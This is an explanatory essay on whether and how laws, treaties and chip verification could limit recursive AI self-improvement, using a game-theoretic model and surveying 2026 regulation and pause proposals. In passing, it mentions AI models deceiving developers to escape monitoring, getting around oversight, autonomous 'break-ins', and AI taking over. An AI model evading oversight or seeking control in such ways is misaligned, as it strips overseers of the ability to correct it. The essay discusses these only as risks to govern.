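A law can hold every developer in a country to the same limit, and an agreement between states can do so across borders, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors. But in early December 2026, no law in force limited how fast AI may help to improve AI. The strongest laws required developers to describe the danger and report some accidents. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Neither the US nor China had signed the two main international statements of the autumn.

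### Two parties and one risky choice

Anthropic wrote in June that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, was that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

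Whether that temptation is real depends on how dangerous each party thinks self-improvement is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) imagines two parties, such as companies or countries, each deciding whether to start self-improvement. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1 and the other party nothing. It also causes an expected damage of r, on the same scale, which both parties suffer equally. The table gives one party's result in each situation.

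| Belief about the danger | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1/4, dangers add up | +0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, dangers add up | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, dangers add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, second start adds no danger | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, each party does better by starting, whatever the other does. An agreement to hold back would leave each of them 0.5 worse off than if both started.

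At r = 3/4, each party still benefits from starting, because it gains 1 and loses only 3/4 from the damage it causes itself. But each also suffers the other's damage, so both end up at −0.5, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, a party that starts loses more than it gains, so even a selfish party would hold back without any law.

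The last row assumes instead that self-improvement either destroys something both parties need or is harmless, and that nobody knows which. Once one party has started, a second party adds no danger by starting too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if her neighbour's candles are already burning, a tenant may as well enjoy her own. It is therefore stable for both to light candles or for neither to. The tenants can drift into the bad outcome because they have always lit candles and only the size of the candles has changed.

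He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two assumptions. At r = 3/2, a party has a reason to start after the other has if its own start would add less than two-thirds as much danger as the first one did.

These cases call for different agreements. In the candle case, neither party wants to cheat if the other is keeping the agreement, so they need assurance that the other is keeping it, which inspectors could provide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party gains by cheating even when the other is honest. At r = 3/4 the gain is 1/4, so the average penalty for cheating has to be larger than that. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, well over the whole benefit of starting.

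The parties may also disagree about r. If one party estimates r at 1/4, it will start. Once it has, the other does better by starting too, even if it estimates r at 3/2, provided it thinks a second start adds no danger. One optimist can therefore cause both parties to start, and persuading that optimist might achieve as much as a treaty would.

Nobody has measured r, so the game doesn't show which row describes the world. The game also treats starting self-improvement as one decision, while companies have been moving into it gradually. Conitzer points out that people could make it a clear-cut decision by defining a red line, which a law can do.

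### The law in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Under a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, developers assess risks including loss of control, and consider whether a model can automate AI research. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and make it restrict or withdraw a model.

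That is a power to block, but it applies mainly to models on the European market. A model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, such as Anthropic's Model 2, can fall outside the Act.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to stop a model.

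California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. As far as anyone knows, the break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. Developers therefore probably did not have to report the break-ins under this law, even though they were the year's most important warnings about autonomous AI.

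New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for a report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois as having a frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their effect depends largely on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance far beyond the state.

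None of these laws caps the share of research that AI may do or requires a person to approve a successor model. But they do give officials information they would need to set such limits.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US government can already act quickly on frontier AI, but an administration can drop such policies just as quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security, according to Goldstein. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

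*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give these powers a legal basis. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Power to block a model | Power over the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government may block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | None directly |
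| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary may block release, and may order an emergency halt | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or the inputs to development, and require human oversight |

MONITOR would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. But a licence to release a model does not restrict how the developer uses it in its own research.

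The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Its regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Breaking the rules would bring civil penalties, and US states could adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

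The bill's largest weakness is its delay. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous project but might not know about it, because the evaluators who would report it are probably among the delayed measures.

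None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that FRONTIER began in July as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state rules. The revised version keeps stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

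### Why inspectors would start with chips

A limit on "inputs" only works if regulators can count the input. Ideas leave no trace and data is easy to copy, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines that only ASML sells. A regulator with a few firms' sales records would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them.

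The chips are also hard to hide when they are running. A hundred thousand high-end chips, with their cooling, draw around 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and the power company has to supply the electricity.

Verification would take three steps, each harder than the last. Inspectors would first count the chips. They would then check where the chips are, either by visiting or by having each chip answer a signal sent from a known place. A chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that place, because no signal travels faster than light. Finally, inspectors would find out what the chips have been used for.

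Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for the last step in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun short stretches to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 5% of its chips for a banned run, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

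Nobody has run such a system across rival states. Brakel (2026) wants countries to invest now in the hardware the system would need, so that a deal between the US and China becomes possible later. Brakel wrote the statement, *We must pressure AI companies*, for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

### What chips can't show

The 95% figure holds only for chips inspectors know about. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it. If the largest seller can lose track of its chips, records of who first bought them are not enough, which strengthens the case for chips that report their location.

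Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same cap allows models with nine times as much effective compute after two years and 81 times as much after four. To compensate, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or limit research into algorithms, which is far harder to monitor.

Counting chips does almost nothing to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it and nobody can recall published weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A cap on training would therefore stop the next generation of models, but anyone could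 still use almost everything that models can do today, including whatever help they give to AI research.

American rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...".

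Early signs suggest that the rule could matter. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This is weak evidence of the size of the effect because the forecast comes from a company that dislikes the rule, but it fits the other evidence that research needs chips. The rule depends on data centres knowing who their real customers are, and a shell company can rent a server as easily as buy one.

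Export rules make a treaty harder to enforce. They hold China back by limiting its access to chips, which gives it a reason to build its own supply. Foreign inspectors would have no sales records for those chips, and a treaty needs China to let the inspectors in. The US might offer to relax the export rules in exchange for inspections, though it would then give up part of its lead.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

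In a statement published on 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland called for mandatory testing before release, evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Türkiye, as well as the president of the European Commission.

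A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and named the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as notable absentees. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

France held its own meeting on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call goes into more detail, and companies signed it too. The companies promised ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which is when self-improvement happens. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that leaves them room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

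Counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. New signatories can still join, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which may explain part of the difference. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, China or the US, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

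Both texts express concern about loss of control, but neither limits the pace of development or mentions self-improvement. They set no common level of risk at which a developer must stop, and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments. Brakel called the September statement an excellent first step but wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe.

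In the game's terms, the statements might shift beliefs about r, and shared incident reports would help. But the statements offer little assurance about what rivals are doing, and they don't bind the two countries whose companies lead the race.

### The case for a negotiated pause

The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development before negotiating. Lifland proposes doing so as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the US would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

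His reason is that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. A slowdown within one country can last only as long as that country's lead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition, led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The ban would start at roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Owners would have to place any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, under monitoring.

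The limit of sixteen H100s follows from the cap of 10^24 operations. Working at a typical 40% of their top speed, sixteen of these chips would need about five years to carry out that many operations, so a group that kept its cluster below the limit could still break the ban, but only very slowly. Better algorithms would let the group achieve more in that time, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Aaron Scher and his three co-authors believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

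### Objections to a pause, and the replies

Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, thinks stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that people would lose benefits, which could include life-saving treatments. Supporters of a pause answer that people could keep using existing AI, and MIRI's draft says so explicitly. This answers much of the objection for ordinary business, where adoption lags years behind invention, but much less of it for problems that today's models can't solve. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on r, since a successful pause leaves both parties worse off if r is 1/4 but saves them from a disaster if r is 3/2.

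A pause might also be impossible to enforce. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as an example of verification that worked, but says such systems took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Supporters of a pause reply that inspectors only need to catch cheating large enough to matter. A secret project with a thousand chips might go unnoticed for years and still fall well short of the frontier. This argument works well for secret training runs but poorly for I. J. Good's loop, where a small project that found a much better algorithm could catch up without more chips. Even a verifiable agreement may not last. The 1987 treaty eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, but it collapsed in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating.

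Amodei thinks the decisive danger is that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a pause, and that its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce America's advantage. The best Chinese model is about three months behind, so a pause by the US alone could use up the lead in about that time. Lifland accepts this danger, so his plan allows the US to resume. The lead might last somewhat longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and rent American chips. Whether China would join depends on its own estimate of r. There is little public evidence of that estimate, though an offer to negotiate would at least produce some.

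Enforcement also concentrates power. An authority that can shut any large data centre could favour some countries' projects over others, and enforcing a ban on certain research means monitoring researchers as well as machines. As supporters point out, a handful of companies that no voter chose make these decisions now, but a treaty led by two governments could replace them with another small group. It would be less dangerous to have inspectors count and report, and let only the member states together order a shutdown, than to give one agency both powers.

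A treaty would also have to say when the pause ends, and people who study the question disagree about this. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group whose task was to list achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member refused to take part because he could imagine no reasonable list. The others' proposals included fixing weaknesses in computer security, deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI, and making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different futures. States could sign without settling this if the pause ended after a fixed period, such as two years, unless they voted to renew it. That would also limit how long anyone held the power to enforce the pause, but it would let a single impatient government threaten to end it.
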